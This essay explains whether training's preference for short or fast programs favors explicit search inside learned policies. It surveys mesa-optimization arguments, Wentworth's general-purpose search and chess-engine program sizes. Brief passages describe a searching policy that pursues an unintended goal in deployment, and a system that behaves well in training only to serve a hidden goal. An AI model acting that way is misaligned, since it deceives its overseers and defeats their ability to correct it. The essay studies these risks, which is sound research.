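# Do simplicity priors or speed priors predict explicit search inside learned policies?

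## What explicit search is, and why its presence in a trained policy is disputed

A policy is a rule that maps observations to actions. In machine learning the rule is usually a neural network, which engineers train by adjusting its parameters in small steps until its actions score well on a large set of training situations. The score constrains which actions the network takes but not how it computes them. The network may try out possible plans each time it acts, which is explicit search, or it may apply rules of thumb learned during training. AI safety researchers have argued since at least 2019 over which of these training tends to produce, and much of the argument depends on whether training favors short programs or fast ones.

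One policy might solve a ten-by-ten maze by breadth-first search. It writes 0 on the entrance, 1 on every open square one step away, 2 on every unmarked open square next to a 1, and so on until it numbers the exit. It then follows the decreasing numbers back to the entrance, and reversing that path gives a shortest route. If the exit is numbered 23, the route has 23 steps, and the policy may have marked nearly every open square to find it. Another policy might instead use turning rules learned from many thousands of mazes, such as taking the corridor that points toward the exit at a fork, or ignoring a corridor that closes within three squares. Each rule depends on only a few nearby squares and applies immediately.

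If both policies take a shortest route through every maze in training, an observer who sees only those moves cannot tell the policies apart. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher, said more generally in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP that behavior in training cannot distinguish a policy with an internal objective from one with a collection of heuristics, although the two may behave very differently on inputs not covered in training.

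Testing a policy on new mazes gives some evidence of whether it searches. Failure on a forty-by-forty maze suggests that it relies on turning rules, but a breadth-first policy with room for only 30 rounds of marking also fails when the exit is more than 30 steps away. In principle, no amount of testing can settle the question. If each square is either wall or open, there are 2^100 (roughly 10^30) ten-by-ten layouts, so a large enough table of stored answers would match breadth-first search move for move on all of them. Only the table's size rules it out, and size is a property of the program, not of its behavior.

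In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. Networks of this design do better with extra computing time, much as a search program would. Bush and colleagues thought complex learned heuristics might also explain this, so they examined the network's internal activations.

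### Planner, world model, objective and prior

In the breadth-first policy, the planner is the loop that marks squares and traces the route back. The same loop would also work on a subway map. The world model is the part that predicts the result of an action, such as that a step up leads to the square above unless a wall is in the way. A world model does not have to be a separate module. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced part of one in a Sokoban network to small blocks of weights that encode how each possible action changes a position. The objective is what the planner uses to rank plans, here the number of steps to the exit.

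*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches through a space of outputs, plans or strategies for elements that score high on an explicitly represented objective. A trained network that meets this definition is a mesa-optimizer, and the training process that produced it is the base optimizer. The definition concerns only internal structure. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but runs no optimization itself, because its designer did the optimizing beforehand.

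One can still assign the cap a "behavioral objective", the goal an observer would infer from its behavior alone. For some systems, that goal is informative even if they do no search. Hubinger's example on AXRP was OpenAI Five, which OpenAI trained to play the video game Dota 2. It was clearly playing to win, but he guessed that internally it was mostly a grab bag of heuristics with little search.

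Inspecting a policy's internals can also mislead us about its objective. Daniel Filan, the podcast's host, described a badly written maze program in which a variable named for utility holds the path length, and a function named as a maximizer actually minimizes it. The program finds the shortest path, but someone who could read only the names would conclude that it sought the longest one.

Explicit search matters for safety because a policy that searches can competently pursue the wrong goal. In Hubinger's example, engineers train a policy on small mazes with a green arrow at the exit, then deploy it on larger mazes with the arrow somewhere in the middle. A policy that plans routes to the arrow would perform perfectly in training but skillfully navigate to the wrong place in deployment. Hubinger and colleagues also worry that training could produce powerful search that nobody intended and,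 in the extreme case, a system that behaves well in training only because doing so serves some other goal.

The other policy's turning rules are amortized heuristics. The term "amortized" comes from accounting, where it means spreading a cost over time. Here, the computation needed to work out a good rule is done once, during training, and is spread over every later use. The rule about corridors that close within three squares may have taken a million training steps to form, but it takes almost no time to apply.

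Description length, also called Kolmogorov complexity, is the number of bits in the shortest program, in some fixed programming language, that does a given job, however long that program takes to run. A list of 1,000 left and right turns with no pattern takes about 1,000 bits, because no program much shorter than the list will reproduce it. A list that alternates left and right 1,000 times takes far fewer, since a short loop can print it.

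Many programs fit any finite training set equally well. A prior, or inductive bias, is the weighting that makes a learning process arrive at some of them more often than others. A simplicity prior gives more weight to shorter programs. If it halves a program's weight for each extra bit, a 600-bit program gets 1,024 times the weight of a 610-bit program with the same behavior. A speed prior also gives less weight to programs that run longer, by an amount that varies between versions.

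### The dispute over the word "search"

In August 2022, two posts on the forum LessWrong showed that people who agreed on the arguments' wording had meant different things by "search". Ivan Vendrov (2022), in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, meant a process that evaluates a number of candidates and returns the best one, so a process is more search-like the more candidates it evaluates. John Wentworth (2022, posting as johnswentworth), in *What's General-Purpose Search*, used a wider definition. He meant a process that takes in a problem or goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that solves the problem or scores well on the goal, regardless of how many candidates it examines.

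Hard cases show how far apart these are. Start with A*, a standard path-finding algorithm. It ranks each square at the edge of the explored region by

f = g + h,

where g is the number of steps from the entrance and h is an optimistic estimate of the steps still to go, for instance the distance to the exit if there were no walls. It always extends the square with the lowest f. With h set to zero, A* spreads out evenly and behaves like breadth-first search. Both men count A* as search. Yet the better the estimate h, the fewer squares A* examines, and with a perfect estimate and no ties it examines only the squares along the best route. By Vendrov's measure the algorithm has then nearly stopped being search, and he accepted this consequence in the discussion under his post: an infinitely efficient search never considers a bad action, and he would call it optimal control.

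Vendrov and Wentworth also agree at first that gradient descent, which repeatedly moves a point a small step in the direction that most reduces a loss, is search. Here the policy itself would run gradient descent internally, separately from the gradient descent used to train it. Vendrov called gradient descent a central example of search, but added that a network that took five such steps in a billion-dimensional space and then acted would not be very search-like, because whatever set the starting point would account for most of the result. Wentworth thinks the number of steps makes no difference.

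The definitions give different results for Gauss-Jordan elimination, the schoolbook method for solving systems of linear equations. Given x + y = 5 and x − y = 1, adding the equations gives 2x = 6, so x = 3 and y = 2. The method never tries a pair of numbers to see how well it fits, and Vendrov thought it strange to call that a search. But it accepts any solvable system of linear equations and returns the answer, so it seems to meet Wentworth's definition unless linear equations are too narrow a class of problems. Oliver Sourbut raised nearly the same objection in a comment on Wentworth's post, using matrix inversion as his example, and proposed reserving "search" for algorithms that evaluate proposals.

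A thermostat compares the current temperature with a desired one and switches the heating accordingly. It crudely represents a goal, but it fails both definitions because it evaluates no alternatives and returns no plan. A lookup table is harder to classify. It evaluates nothing, so it is not search in the narrow sense, but one participant in the discussion under Vendrov's post complained that the wide sense would admit it. A defender of the wide sense replied that methods specific to a small number of problems do not count. That reply excludes a table of a few hundred mazes, but not a table of all 2^100 layouts, which takes in a wide class of problems and returns a route for each. Wentworth's definition describes inputs and outputs, so it has trouble excluding anything that has the right ones.

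A network that scores two candidate moves and plays the better one ranks just above zero on Vendrov's scale. It meets Wentworth's definition only if the scoring is part of a procedure that can take on many different goals, rather than serving one narrow task.

| Case | Vendrov: evaluates many candidates | Wentworth: broad range of problems in, plan out |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | No | No for a few problems; unclear for a table of everything |
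| Thermostat | No | No |
| A* | Yes, less so as its estimate improves | Yes |
| Gradient descent | Yes for many steps, hardly for five | Yes |
| Gauss-Jordan elimination | No | Yes, unless linear equations are too narrow a class |
| Network comparing two moves | Barely | Only if its goal can vary widely |
| Person planning an errand | Barely | Yes |

The case in the last row mattered most to Wentworth. Someone planning a trip to the grocery store works from constraints instead of listing possible trips and scoring them. They choose a time first because their calendar is tight, leave the choice of store for later because there are many, and put the trip at the end of the day because frozen food has to go straight home. Each constraint rules out many plans without examining them individually. Vendrov estimated that human problem solvers evaluate perhaps a few dozen possibilities directly, and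 called such reasoning not very search-like. *Searching for Search* (2022), a post written at the research company Conjecture, pointed out that this kind of reasoning makes search harder to find inside a network. A chess program might search over threats it must answer without ever representing a list of complete candidate lines, so an experiment that looks for such lists would miss the search. The post concluded that researchers did not yet know what "search" is.

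The dispute was partly about definitions, as Vendrov came to think. When pressed about AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, he distinguished the full program, which considers tens of thousands of positions before a move, from its policy network, which proposes moves without that procedure. He expected that the network alone does not search, but another participant was sure that it does. Vendrov then loosened his definition of search to mean, roughly, a process that behaves as if it were iterating over solutions, especially on inputs unlike those in training.

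If search is defined by behavior, we can't ask how many bits it takes or how long it runs, because programs of very different length and speed can behave the same way. Hubinger gave this reason on AXRP for defining search by its structure. To estimate how likely training is to produce an optimizer, he argued, one has to know what an optimizer looks like inside and how simple it is. The structural definition is therefore better for comparing priors. Under it, explicit search is run-time computation that considers several candidate actions or plans, scores them against a goal and returns the best. Wentworth's general-purpose search is a wider notion, and a policy may show either without the other.

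Bush and colleagues offer a version of the structural test that experimenters can apply. They count a policy as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. The test doesn't require an explicit world model, because the policy may predict consequences by any method. The giant table fails the test because it doesn't evaluate plans when it runs.

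Some substantive disagreement remained once the terms were clear. Wentworth argued that a general procedure, such as relaxing a problem, can itself produce good heuristics. For example, if you ignore the walls of a maze, the solution to that easier problem gives the estimate h that guides A*. In a comment on Wentworth's post, Vendrov called this a strong argument for expecting something like A* inside trained networks, contrary to his own post. He still objected to the claim that training favors search because search is compact.

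### The 2019 hypothesis

That claim goes back to Hubinger and colleagues, who hypothesized that "penalizing description length will favor mesa-optimizers while penalizing time complexity will disfavor them." They reasoned that either the base optimizer works out how to solve mazes in advance and stores the results as heuristics, or the policy works out a route at run time. A penalty on description length favors search because a compact search routine takes fewer bits than the stored heuristics. Search also takes time to run, so a penalty on running time pushes the base optimizer to do more of the computation in advance.

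In an invented example, the turning rules take 3,000 bits and 200 operations per move, and breadth-first search takes 600 bits and 5,000 operations. A penalty on bits alone favors breadth-first search, while a penalty on operations alone favors the turning rules. If a learning process penalizes both, the result depends on their relative weight, which the hypothesis does not specify.

Hubinger and colleagues argued that a tabular model, which learns the output for every input separately, can never be a mesa-optimizer, while a base optimizer that looks for the shortest source code that solves a task could more plausibly produce one. They found it less clear whether realistic training methods would, and they ran no experiments. They also offered a conjecture, which they labeled speculative, that neither the smallest nor the shallowest circuit that solves a problem can be a mesa-optimizer.

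How heavily a penalty on running time weighs against search depends on what one means by search. The penalty is large for a policy that enumerates thousands of complete plans, but much smaller for one that relaxes constraints and examines a few dozen options, so the case against the second kind of search is weaker. Vendrov's argument against search is based on the computation and memory it uses. He makes an exception for domains with few regularities for heuristics to exploit, such as a randomized maze, where search uses little or no extra computation or memory.

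## The argument that a preference for short programs favors search

Hubinger and colleagues based their claim about description length on the idea that search compresses a complex policy. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Good performance on some tasks requires complex behavior.
2. Training prefers policies with short descriptions.
3. A search routine plus an objective is a shorter description of that behavior than a list of rules or stored answers.
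4. So training tends to find policies that search.

The argument's main examples are chess, Go and shogi. These games have a vast number of possible positions, but one strategy, looking ahead through a tree of moves guided by heuristics, plays well in all of them. *Searching for Search* compares a book of optimal chess openings with a much shorter program that searches the consequences of moves and could hypothetically find the same openings.

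### Which tasks leave room for compression

"Complex" behavior here has to take many bits to list case by case, yet be regular enough for a short program to generate. The word can't mean that no short program produces the behavior, since the search routine would be such a program.

Search can do little to shorten a tic-tac-toe policy, because a player can avoid ever losing by following a few rules in order: complete a line if possible, otherwise block the opponent's line, otherwise create or prevent a double threat, and otherwise take the center or a corner. Hubinger and colleagues concluded that training doesn't need to produce search for this game. If the rules take 300 bits, search can save at most 300 bits, and in practice far less, because a program that looks ahead must also contain the eight winning lines and the order of turns. The search program could still be slightly shorter in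 some programming languages, so the argument gives little reason to expect a tic-tac-toe policy to search but doesn't rule it out.

Search doesn't make a policy shorter when the correct outputs have no pattern. Suppose someone flips a coin to label each of 10,000 images "cat" or "dog" and trains a network to reproduce the labels. Listing the labels takes 10,000 bits. There are fewer than 2^9,990 programs shorter than 9,990 bits, so such programs can produce fewer than one in 1,000 of the 2^10,000 possible labelings. A policy that searches needs an objective that scores the right label above the wrong one for every image, so the objective has to contain the labels. Adding the search routine makes the policy longer than the list alone.

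A game described in the comments on *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, the forum version of this part of the paper by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, seems to require search. It uses SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles any text into 256 bits with no usable pattern. On each turn a player adds the letter A or B to a string, and SHA-256 turns the result into a new string. The first player wins if the string after ten turns begins with a 1. No heuristic can tell which letter is better, so a player seemingly has to look ahead. The game was a reply to a commenter who had argued that heuristics alone can reach any level of performance. That commenter agreed and limited the claim to "realistic" tasks, but could not define them.

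If the game always starts from an empty string, a simplicity prior favors memorization over search. A first player with a fixed strategy can then face only 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 situations, one for each sequence of replies so far. Storing a choice for each takes 31 bits, far fewer than a program that computes SHA-256. The commenter also suggested a one-player version that starts from a random string. Both versions require looking ahead, but computing hashes and comparing the outcomes is the shorter description only in the second, because there are far too many starting strings to store an answer for each.

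### Storing one route or searching for it

Hubinger and colleagues argued that even training on a single maze could favor search, if the maze is long and complicated enough and the pressure toward short descriptions is strong enough. The policy receives the maze as input and has to output a path from start to finish. It can either store the path as a list of turns or contain a general program for finding paths.

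A traveler who never turns back has at most three choices at each step: left, right or straight on. Storing one of three choices takes log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits, so a route of L moves takes about

1.58 × L bits.

If a breadth-first search program takes 1,000 bits, whatever the maze, then a stored 400-move route is shorter, at 634 bits. The two are equally long at about 630 moves, and a 2,000-move route takes 3,170 bits. Under a prior that halves a program's weight for each extra bit, every additional move triples the weight of the search program relative to the stored route. At 640 moves, the search program has about 21,000 times the weight. It also solves every other maze, although training included only one.

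The break-even point depends on the assumed length of the search program. At 600 bits, the figure in the earlier example, it falls to about 380 moves. At either length, the maze has to be large for search to be the shorter program. A route through a ten-by-ten maze has at most 99 moves and takes at most 157 bits to store, so a policy trained on one such maze should memorize the route. Even a route that visited every square of a 25-by-25 maze would take only 989 bits.

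The calculation also overstates how many bits it takes to store a route. In a corridor there is only one way to go, so a policy that can see the walls needs to store a choice only at forks. If each fork offers two ways onward, that is one bit per fork, and the 1,000-bit search program becomes shorter only after about 1,000 forks. With a fork every five squares, the route would have to be about 5,000 moves long.

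A preference for short programs favors search at much shorter route lengths when the policy must solve more mazes. A 23-move route takes about 36 bits to store, so 28 such routes take more than 1,000 bits, not counting what the policy needs to recognize which maze it is in. This also assumes that the policy receives the maze as input. A policy that had to remember the maze would need to store a map, which usually takes more bits than one route through it, so the size of the world model matters as well as the size of the planner.

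### Short programs that do not search

Comparing search with a stored route is a weak test, because other short programs can also solve many mazes. For example, dead-end filling solves any maze without loops. It fills in every open square that has only one open neighbor, apart from the entrance and the exit, and repeats this until nothing changes, which leaves only the route open. It is roughly as short as breadth-first search, but it never compares candidate routes or scores them against a goal. It arguably meets Wentworth's wide definition of search but not the structural one. The maze example therefore supports a preference for general procedures over memorized lists, which is a weaker conclusion than a preference for explicit search.

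A defender of the argument can reply that dead-end filling works only on a narrow class of problems. A policy that also has to solve mazes with loops, schedule deliveries and play chess would need a special method for each, and as tasks are added, one general search routine eventually takes fewer bits than all the special methods together. How many tasks are needed depends on how varied they are and how much the special methods have in common.

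A general search routine needs knowledge about its task to be efficient, and that knowledge makes the program longer. A commenter on Hubinger and colleagues' forum post pointed out that many problems that are hard in general become easy if they have a particular structure. Finding the longest path through a network of one-way links, for example, is hard in general but easy if no path can return to its starting point. A program benefits from this structure only if it contains a method that exploits it, so the shortest search routine may be too slow to be usable. One of the paper's authors agreed that the difficulty of building an optimizer varies with the environment, but expected environments to differ mainly in how much optimization they need.

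Neural networks may also have to pay for the same routine many times. *Searching for Search* discusses transformers, the networks behind most large language models, which pass information through a fixed stack of layers without looping back. If the layers don't share weights, a transformer that uses a subroutine repeatedly has to learn it separately in each place. Breadth-first search repeats its marking step once for each move of the route. Suppose this step accounts for 400 of the program's 1,000 bits. For a 631-move route, 631 separately learned copies and the remaining 600 bits come to

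600 + 631 × 400 = 253,000 bits,

compared with about 1,000 bits for the stored route. A programming language with loops could describe identical copies briefly, but training that sets each layer's weights separately has no such shorthand. A recurrent network, which applies the same weights repeatedly, needs only one copy. The maze argument therefore works much better for networks with weight sharing.

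### Wentworth's case for a general routine

Wentworth accepted the compression argument and added reasons to expect the short policy to contain general-purpose search. If training includes a wide variety of problems, a policy has to be general to do well, and a preference for compactness favors a few general pieces over many specialized ones.

One reason a preference for short programs may favor search is that a search routine can call itself. To find a route from Los Angeles to Seattle, a program can find a route from Los Angeles to Sacramento and another from Sacramento to Seattle. Both are path-finding problems, so the same routine can solve them if it accepts the start and destination as inputs. Wentworth calls such a routine retargetable. A routine with Seattle built in as its destination couldn't plan the trip to Sacramento.

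A retargetable routine, which accepts many goals, can take fewer bits than a separate routine for each goal. Suppose a task involves 20 kinds of subproblem. Separate routines of 300 bits each take 6,000 bits, while one retargetable routine of 1,000 bits, plus 20 bits to specify each subproblem, takes 1,400. Such a routine can therefore shorten even a policy that pursues only one final goal. Vendrov replied that this creates a bias toward search only in recurrent networks, not in transformers. Weight sharing limits the maze argument in the same way.

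Splitting a problem can also save time. A program that tries every 20-move sequence, with three choices per move, examines 3^20 (about 3.5 billion) sequences. If it knows which square the route passes through halfway, it can solve two ten-move problems and examine only 2 × 3^10 (about 118,000). The difficulty is finding such a square. Wentworth's *Mazes and Duality* gives the example of a barrier that cuts a maze in two except for a single gap. Every route from one side to the other has to pass through the gap, so the gap splits the problem.

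The barrier also illustrates his claim that heuristics tend to depend more on the environment than on the goal. A maze with 100 open squares has 9,900 possible trips between two different squares. If the barrier leaves 50 squares on each side, knowing where the gap is helps with 5,000 of them. Recording which side each square is on takes at most 100 bits, and identifying the gap takes seven more. A policy can store this information once and use it for all 5,000 trips.

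As with the grocery trip, someone with a tight calendar can plan a meeting, a workout or a trip to the movies by choosing a time first. Wentworth attributed this pattern to constraints that an environment imposes on many goals at once, such as limited time and money or the laws of physics. Sharing heuristics among goals saves bits, and using them saves computation time. But training has worked out these heuristics in advance, so the policy he describes combines search with amortized heuristics. Finding such a heuristic in a trained network would not count against his view.

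A policy can also generate heuristics by relaxing a problem, instead of storing them. In Wentworth's example, ignoring a maze's walls gives an estimate of distance. One relaxation method can replace many stored heuristics, which saves bits, and the heuristics it produces reduce the number of plans the policy has to examine. But generating them takes some time on each run.

Leon Lang, commenting on the post, doubted that "relax the problem" is a clear instruction. A program has to identify which constraints it can usefully ignore, and Lang suspected that this requires prior understanding of how problems are structured. If so, the method takes more bits to specify than its one-line summary. Wentworth also mentioned caching, or storing the solutions to common subproblems, which he saw as a way to speed up search rather than guide it.

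| Feature | Effect on description length | Effect on running time |
|---|---|---|
| Retargetable routine that calls itself | Shorter, if the network can reuse weights | Shorter, if the subproblems are well chosen |
| Heuristics shared among goals | Shorter than separate heuristics for each goal | Shorter |
| Problem relaxation | Shorter than storing many heuristics | Usually shorter, after the cost of generating the heuristic |
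| Cached solutions | Longer, if the policy stores them permanently | Shorter |

The savings in bits support the premise that search is the shorter description, while the savings in time address the separate objection that search is too slow for a trained network to use.

Thane Ruthenis offered Wentworth an argument that relies on neither kind of saving. Agents in the real world often face situations unlike any they have met, so they can't have memorized a response. If failure is fatal, this creates direct pressure for general problem-solving, whatever the agent's description length. Ruthenis saw something similar in machine learning, where engineers avoid repeating training examples. Wentworth agreed that his post had missed this point. The argument applies only as far as the new examples differ from the old ones, because a rule of thumb learned on a million mazes may work well on the next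 maze of the same kind.

### Why training might miss the shortest program

The remaining premise is that training favors policies with short descriptions. As support, Hubinger and colleagues cited penalties on the network's parameters, weight sharing, and evidence that neural networks tend to fit simple functions even without penalties. They also noted that a network of limited size has to use its capacity efficiently. Wentworth argued that a policy that needs fewer parameters leaves more of them free to vary, so it occupies more of the space of possible networks and training is more likely to find it. Vendrov denied that any of this amounts to a preference for low Kolmogorov complexity.

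Even with that preference, gradient descent might not reach the shortest program. It improves a network in small steps, so it can miss a good program if all the similar programs perform badly. Hubinger and colleagues thought this could be a serious obstacle, because much of a search algorithm may need to be in place before performance improves. For example, a breadth-first routine that marks squares but can't trace a route back from the exit solves no mazes. Each new turning rule can solve a few more mazes by itself, so training could keep adding rules and never reach the shorter search program.

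Search could also develop gradually. A chess policy that looks one turn ahead avoids some blunders, and looking two turns ahead avoids more. Each stage improves performance, so gradient descent has a path to follow. Whether such a path exists probably depends on the task. Looking a few squares ahead helps much less in a maze whose dead ends are 50 squares long.

The number of steps a network can take is another limit. The post *Searching for Searching for Search* argues that a neural network can't directly implement an unlimited search because it computes its output in a fixed number of steps, so it has to approximate search with a series of heuristics. In the single-maze example, breadth-first search is the shorter description only when the route exceeds about 630 moves, but the search then needs more than 630 rounds of marking. A 100-layer network that carries out one round per layer would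 run out of layers before the search reached the exit, while the stored route would still work.

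## Bits for the planner against bits for the world model

A breadth-first routine for a maze is a short program partly because it has little to predict beyond which steps the walls block. A policy that uses search to drive a car has to predict much more, such as how far the car slides in the rain and what a cyclist is likely to do at a junction. The world model needed for this could take up nearly all of the policy's bits, and a policy made of learned rules may need much of the same information. Whether search shortens the whole policy depends on how much of that information the rules need.

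The length of a searching policy, in bits, is roughly

P + W + O + Hₛ,

where P is the planner, W the world model, O the objective and Hₛ the heuristics that keep the search from examining too many plans. The length of an amortized policy is roughly

Hₐ + Wₐ,

where Hₐ is its heuristics and Wₐ is whatever part of the world model they rely on. Subtracting the second length from the first gives

(P + O) + (W − Wₐ) − (Hₐ − Hₛ).

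If the result is negative, the searching policy is shorter. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Joe Carlsmith describes a similar sum that Hubinger used in 2022, which adds the lengths of a world model, an optimization procedure and a goal. Carlsmith warns that these parts may not separate so cleanly in a real network. For example, pursuing a different goal may require different reasoning, and therefore a longer planner.

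If both policies need the same world model, W and Wₐ cancel, however large they are. The searching policy is then shorter only if its planner and objective take fewer bits than the extra heuristics that a policy without search has to store. In an invented example, the world model takes a million bits, the planner 1,000, the objective 50 and the amortized policy's heuristics 20,000. If the searching policy needs 18,000 bits of heuristics, it is 950 bits shorter. If it needs 19,500, it is 550 bits longer.

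An efficient search may well need most of the heuristics. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so looking six moves ahead (three by each player) without heuristics means examining 35^6, or about 1.8 billion, sequences. To avoid this, a program needs heuristics that pick out the moves worth examining and estimate which side is better off where the look-ahead stops. A player who never looks ahead needs much the same knowledge to pick a good move. The more the two sets of heuristics overlap, the smaller Hₐ − Hₛ becomes, and with enough overlap even a small planner may add more bits than it saves.

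The objective probably adds few bits once the policy has a world model. Carlsmith imagines a model with 2^50 (about 10^15) concepts that could serve as goals, so a 50-bit pointer to one of them could specify the objective. He is wary of relying heavily on this picture because nobody knows whether networks store goals as pointers.

### How large the parts are in chess

We can put numbers on these quantities for chess, because hobbyists have long competed to write the shortest program that plays it. *Toledo Nanochess* (Óscar Toledo, 2009) presents a C program that follows the full rules of movement, including castling, en passant and promotion to any piece, and looks six moves ahead. Its source code takes 1,326 bytes, or 10,608 bits, including the rules, the starting position, the piece values, the search and the code that reads and prints moves. The planner is only a fraction of that. It tries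 each legal move, calls itself to find the opponent's best reply, and keeps the move that leaves the opponent worst off.

Code for the rules makes up a good part of the rest. Mark Lefler, who programmed the engine Komodo 9, says in ChessBase's *The world's smallest chess engines* that castling and en passant take a lot of code to get right. Toledo's smaller program, Picochess, omits both and promotes pawns only to queens, which helps bring it down to 1,009 bytes. The project page *Super Micro Chess Engine Icon* describes an even shorter engine, whose source code is about 670 characters in a basic version and about 750 with the full rules.

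Programs written in machine code are smaller still. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, Toledo Atomchess took 481 bytes when Toledo released it in 2015, so it fits in a boot sector, the 512-byte block that a PC loads first. The smallest program described in LeanChess' *Lean Introduction* takes 288 bytes. It examines every move to a fixed depth, normally three, and judges positions only by counting pieces. It leaves out castling, en passant, promotion and the detection of checkmate. H. G. Muller, another author of tiny engines, proposed that a chess program should be able to finish more than half its games against an opponent that plays random legal moves. LeanChess seems to fail this test, so it is small partly because it doesn't do everything a chess program should.

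Stronger engines also search, but many score positions with a trained neural network. Stockfish's developers announced in the post *introducing nnue evaluation* that the free engine could use one. Nathan Rugg maintains a version of Stockfish 19 for web browsers and lists its sizes in Stockfish.js' *The Stockfish chess engine in Web Assembly (WASM)*. The full build is about 94 megabytes, and a lite build with a much smaller network is about 1.6 megabytes, including the search code. So the network must take up at least 92 megabytes of the full build, or about 740 million bits, which is about 70,000 times the length of Nanochess.

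| Program | Rules | Bytes | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeanChess | Reduced | 288 | 2,304 |
| Super Micro Chess Engine | Full | about 750 | about 6,000 |
| Toledo Picochess | Reduced | 1,009 | 8,072 |
| Toledo Nanochess | Full | 1,326 | 10,608 |
| Stockfish 19, lite browser build | Full | about 1.6 million | about 13 million |
| Stockfish 19, full browser build | Full | about 94 million | about 750 million |

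Stockfish's network estimates who is winning, so it belongs to Hₛ rather than W. In chess, W is the rules, which determine what follows from a move and take a few thousand bits at most, so nearly all the bits go into heuristics. In driving, W may be the larger part. In both cases, the planner is a very small share of a strong policy's bits.

File sizes give only an upper limit on the bits a network needs. In February 2026 a Stockfish contributor removed a group of the network's inputs and saved 13 megabytes, according to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260204-1726* (2026). The smaller version passed tests for loss of strength over about 80,000 games. According to Stockfish's release note for version 19, the developers also removed redundant inputs and added more useful ones, which made the program both smaller and stronger. The 13 megabytes equal 104 million bits, nearly 10,000 times the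 length of Nanochess. If the developers of a leading engine can overestimate Hₛ by that much, nobody can determine the sign of a 10,000-bit difference by comparing the sizes of trained networks.

The lite build is evidence that search can replace a lot of heuristics. Rugg describes it as far stronger than any human, although it has about a sixtieth of the full build's bits. An equally strong program that didn't search would have to store much of what the lite build computes at run time, which would probably take more than 10,000 bits. So the shorter program for strong chess is probably one that searches. But how many bits search saves depends on how long the program may run. A program of only a few thousand bits, with no heuristics, could play perfectly by searching every line to the end of the game, but it would take far too long to choose even its first move.

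### Whether a small share means a weak preference

Suppose a policy has a world model of a billion bits and a planner of 10,000 bits, about the length of Nanochess. The planner is then 0.001% of the policy. If engineers merge 100 such policies, each trained on a different task, sharing one world model saves 99 billion bits, while sharing one planner saves only 990,000. A network with one shared world model and separate rules for each task would get nearly all of these savings without any search. Evidence that networks share knowledge across tasks is therefore weak evidence that they search.

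Once the tasks share a world model, the remaining comparison is between the planner and the other rules. Suppose the planner takes 10,000 bits, and each task needs either 1,000 bits of rules or a 50-bit objective for the planner to pursue. If the search needs no heuristics, planning is shorter from 11 tasks onward, since 10,000 + 11 × 50 = 10,550 and 11 × 1,000 = 11,000. If the search still needs 900 of each task's 1,000 bits of rules, planning is shorter only above 200 tasks. If it needs 950, planning is never shorter, because the objective takes up the 50 bits saved on each task. Wentworth's argument that many heuristics serve many goals at once applies to both kinds of policy, so it doesn't settle which of these cases is typical.

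The planner's tiny share of the bits might suggest that a simplicity prior hardly distinguishes search from heuristics. Carlsmith made a similar argument about goals. He supposed that a network with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. That is at most a million parameters per concept, so a simpler goal could save at most about a millionth of the network's capacity. Treating goals as pointers, he put the saving at no more than 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of the capacity. He concluded that differences in simplicity between goals are probably very small.

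A literal simplicity prior halves a program's weight for each extra bit, so the relative weight of two programs depends only on the difference in their lengths. A difference of 10,000 bits gives the shorter program 2^10,000, or about 10^3,010, times the weight of the longer one, whether they share a thousand other bits or a trillion. Even Carlsmith's 50 bits make the simpler goal about 10^15 times as likely. Inferring a weak preference because the difference is a small share of the total length requires another premise about how training works.

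One such premise is that training favors short programs much less strongly. If a program's weight halved only every 10,000 bits, the planner would change the odds by a factor of two. If it halved every billion bits, the planner would make almost no difference. Noise from the starting parameters, the order of the examples and other accidents of training has a similar effect, because it can favor one network over another. Suppose this noise shifts the comparison between two policies by a random amount, normally distributed with mean zero and a standard deviation of a million bits. The policy that is 10,000 bits shorter then comes out ahead only 50.4% of the time.

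Carlsmith's preferred explanation of why training favors simplicity is that a network that does one job with fewer parameters has more left for other jobs, and so can score higher. On this account, the share of the network's capacity that is freed does matter. Freeing 0.001% would probably improve the score too little to have much effect on training. He also described another possibility, that the random starting point already favors simple functions before any reward comes in. The strength of that bias wouldn't depend on the value of freed parameters, so it would have to be determined empirically.

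The bits might also nearly cancel. For example, the planner might take 10,000 bits and save 9,990 bits of heuristics. The number of programs can also offset a difference in length, because a prior over programs adds up the weights of all the programs of a given kind. Suppose that an amortized policy consists of 1,000 separate rules that can be stored in any order without changing its behavior. Each of the 1,000 factorial orders, or about 2^8,529, gives a different program, and together these programs have the same weight as a single program 8,529 bits shorter. An amortized policy that is 10,000 bits longer than a search policy can therefore make up most of its disadvantage. The search's own heuristics may also come in any order, so the correction depends on which policy has more interchangeable parts.

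The literal prior gives a nearly certain answer about whether a policy will search, but the answer depends on a difference between large quantities that nobody has measured to within 10,000 bits. With a weaker or noisier preference, not knowing the sign of that difference matters less, but the prior also predicts less.

### Priors over behaviors and priors over programs

The accounting has so far compared two particular programs. Kolmogorov complexity, by contrast, is a property of a behavior, whichever program produces it. The planner, world model, objective and heuristics of a searching policy together compute its actions, so they are one description of its behavior. Its Kolmogorov complexity, K, therefore satisfies

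K(behavior) ≤ P + W + O + Hₛ + c,

where c is a constant for the code that connects the parts.

Nanochess is deterministic, so in principle someone could run it on every chess position and store its replies in a table. The table would have more than 10^40 entries, but it would play the same moves. Nanochess itself describes this behavior in about 10,600 bits. A prior over behaviors gives this way of playing a single weight and doesn't distinguish the engine from the table, while a prior over programs gives the table essentially no weight because it takes so many more bits.

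The same problem arises with less extreme programs. Engineers can train a network to copy an engine that chooses its moves by search, and the network may learn to do this with millions of bits of heuristics. If the copy were perfect, its behavior would be as simple as the engine's. So evidence that training favors simple behavior would not show whether the network searches. Some of the evidence Carlsmith cites for a simplicity bias has this limitation, because it concerns which functions networks compute, not how they compute them.

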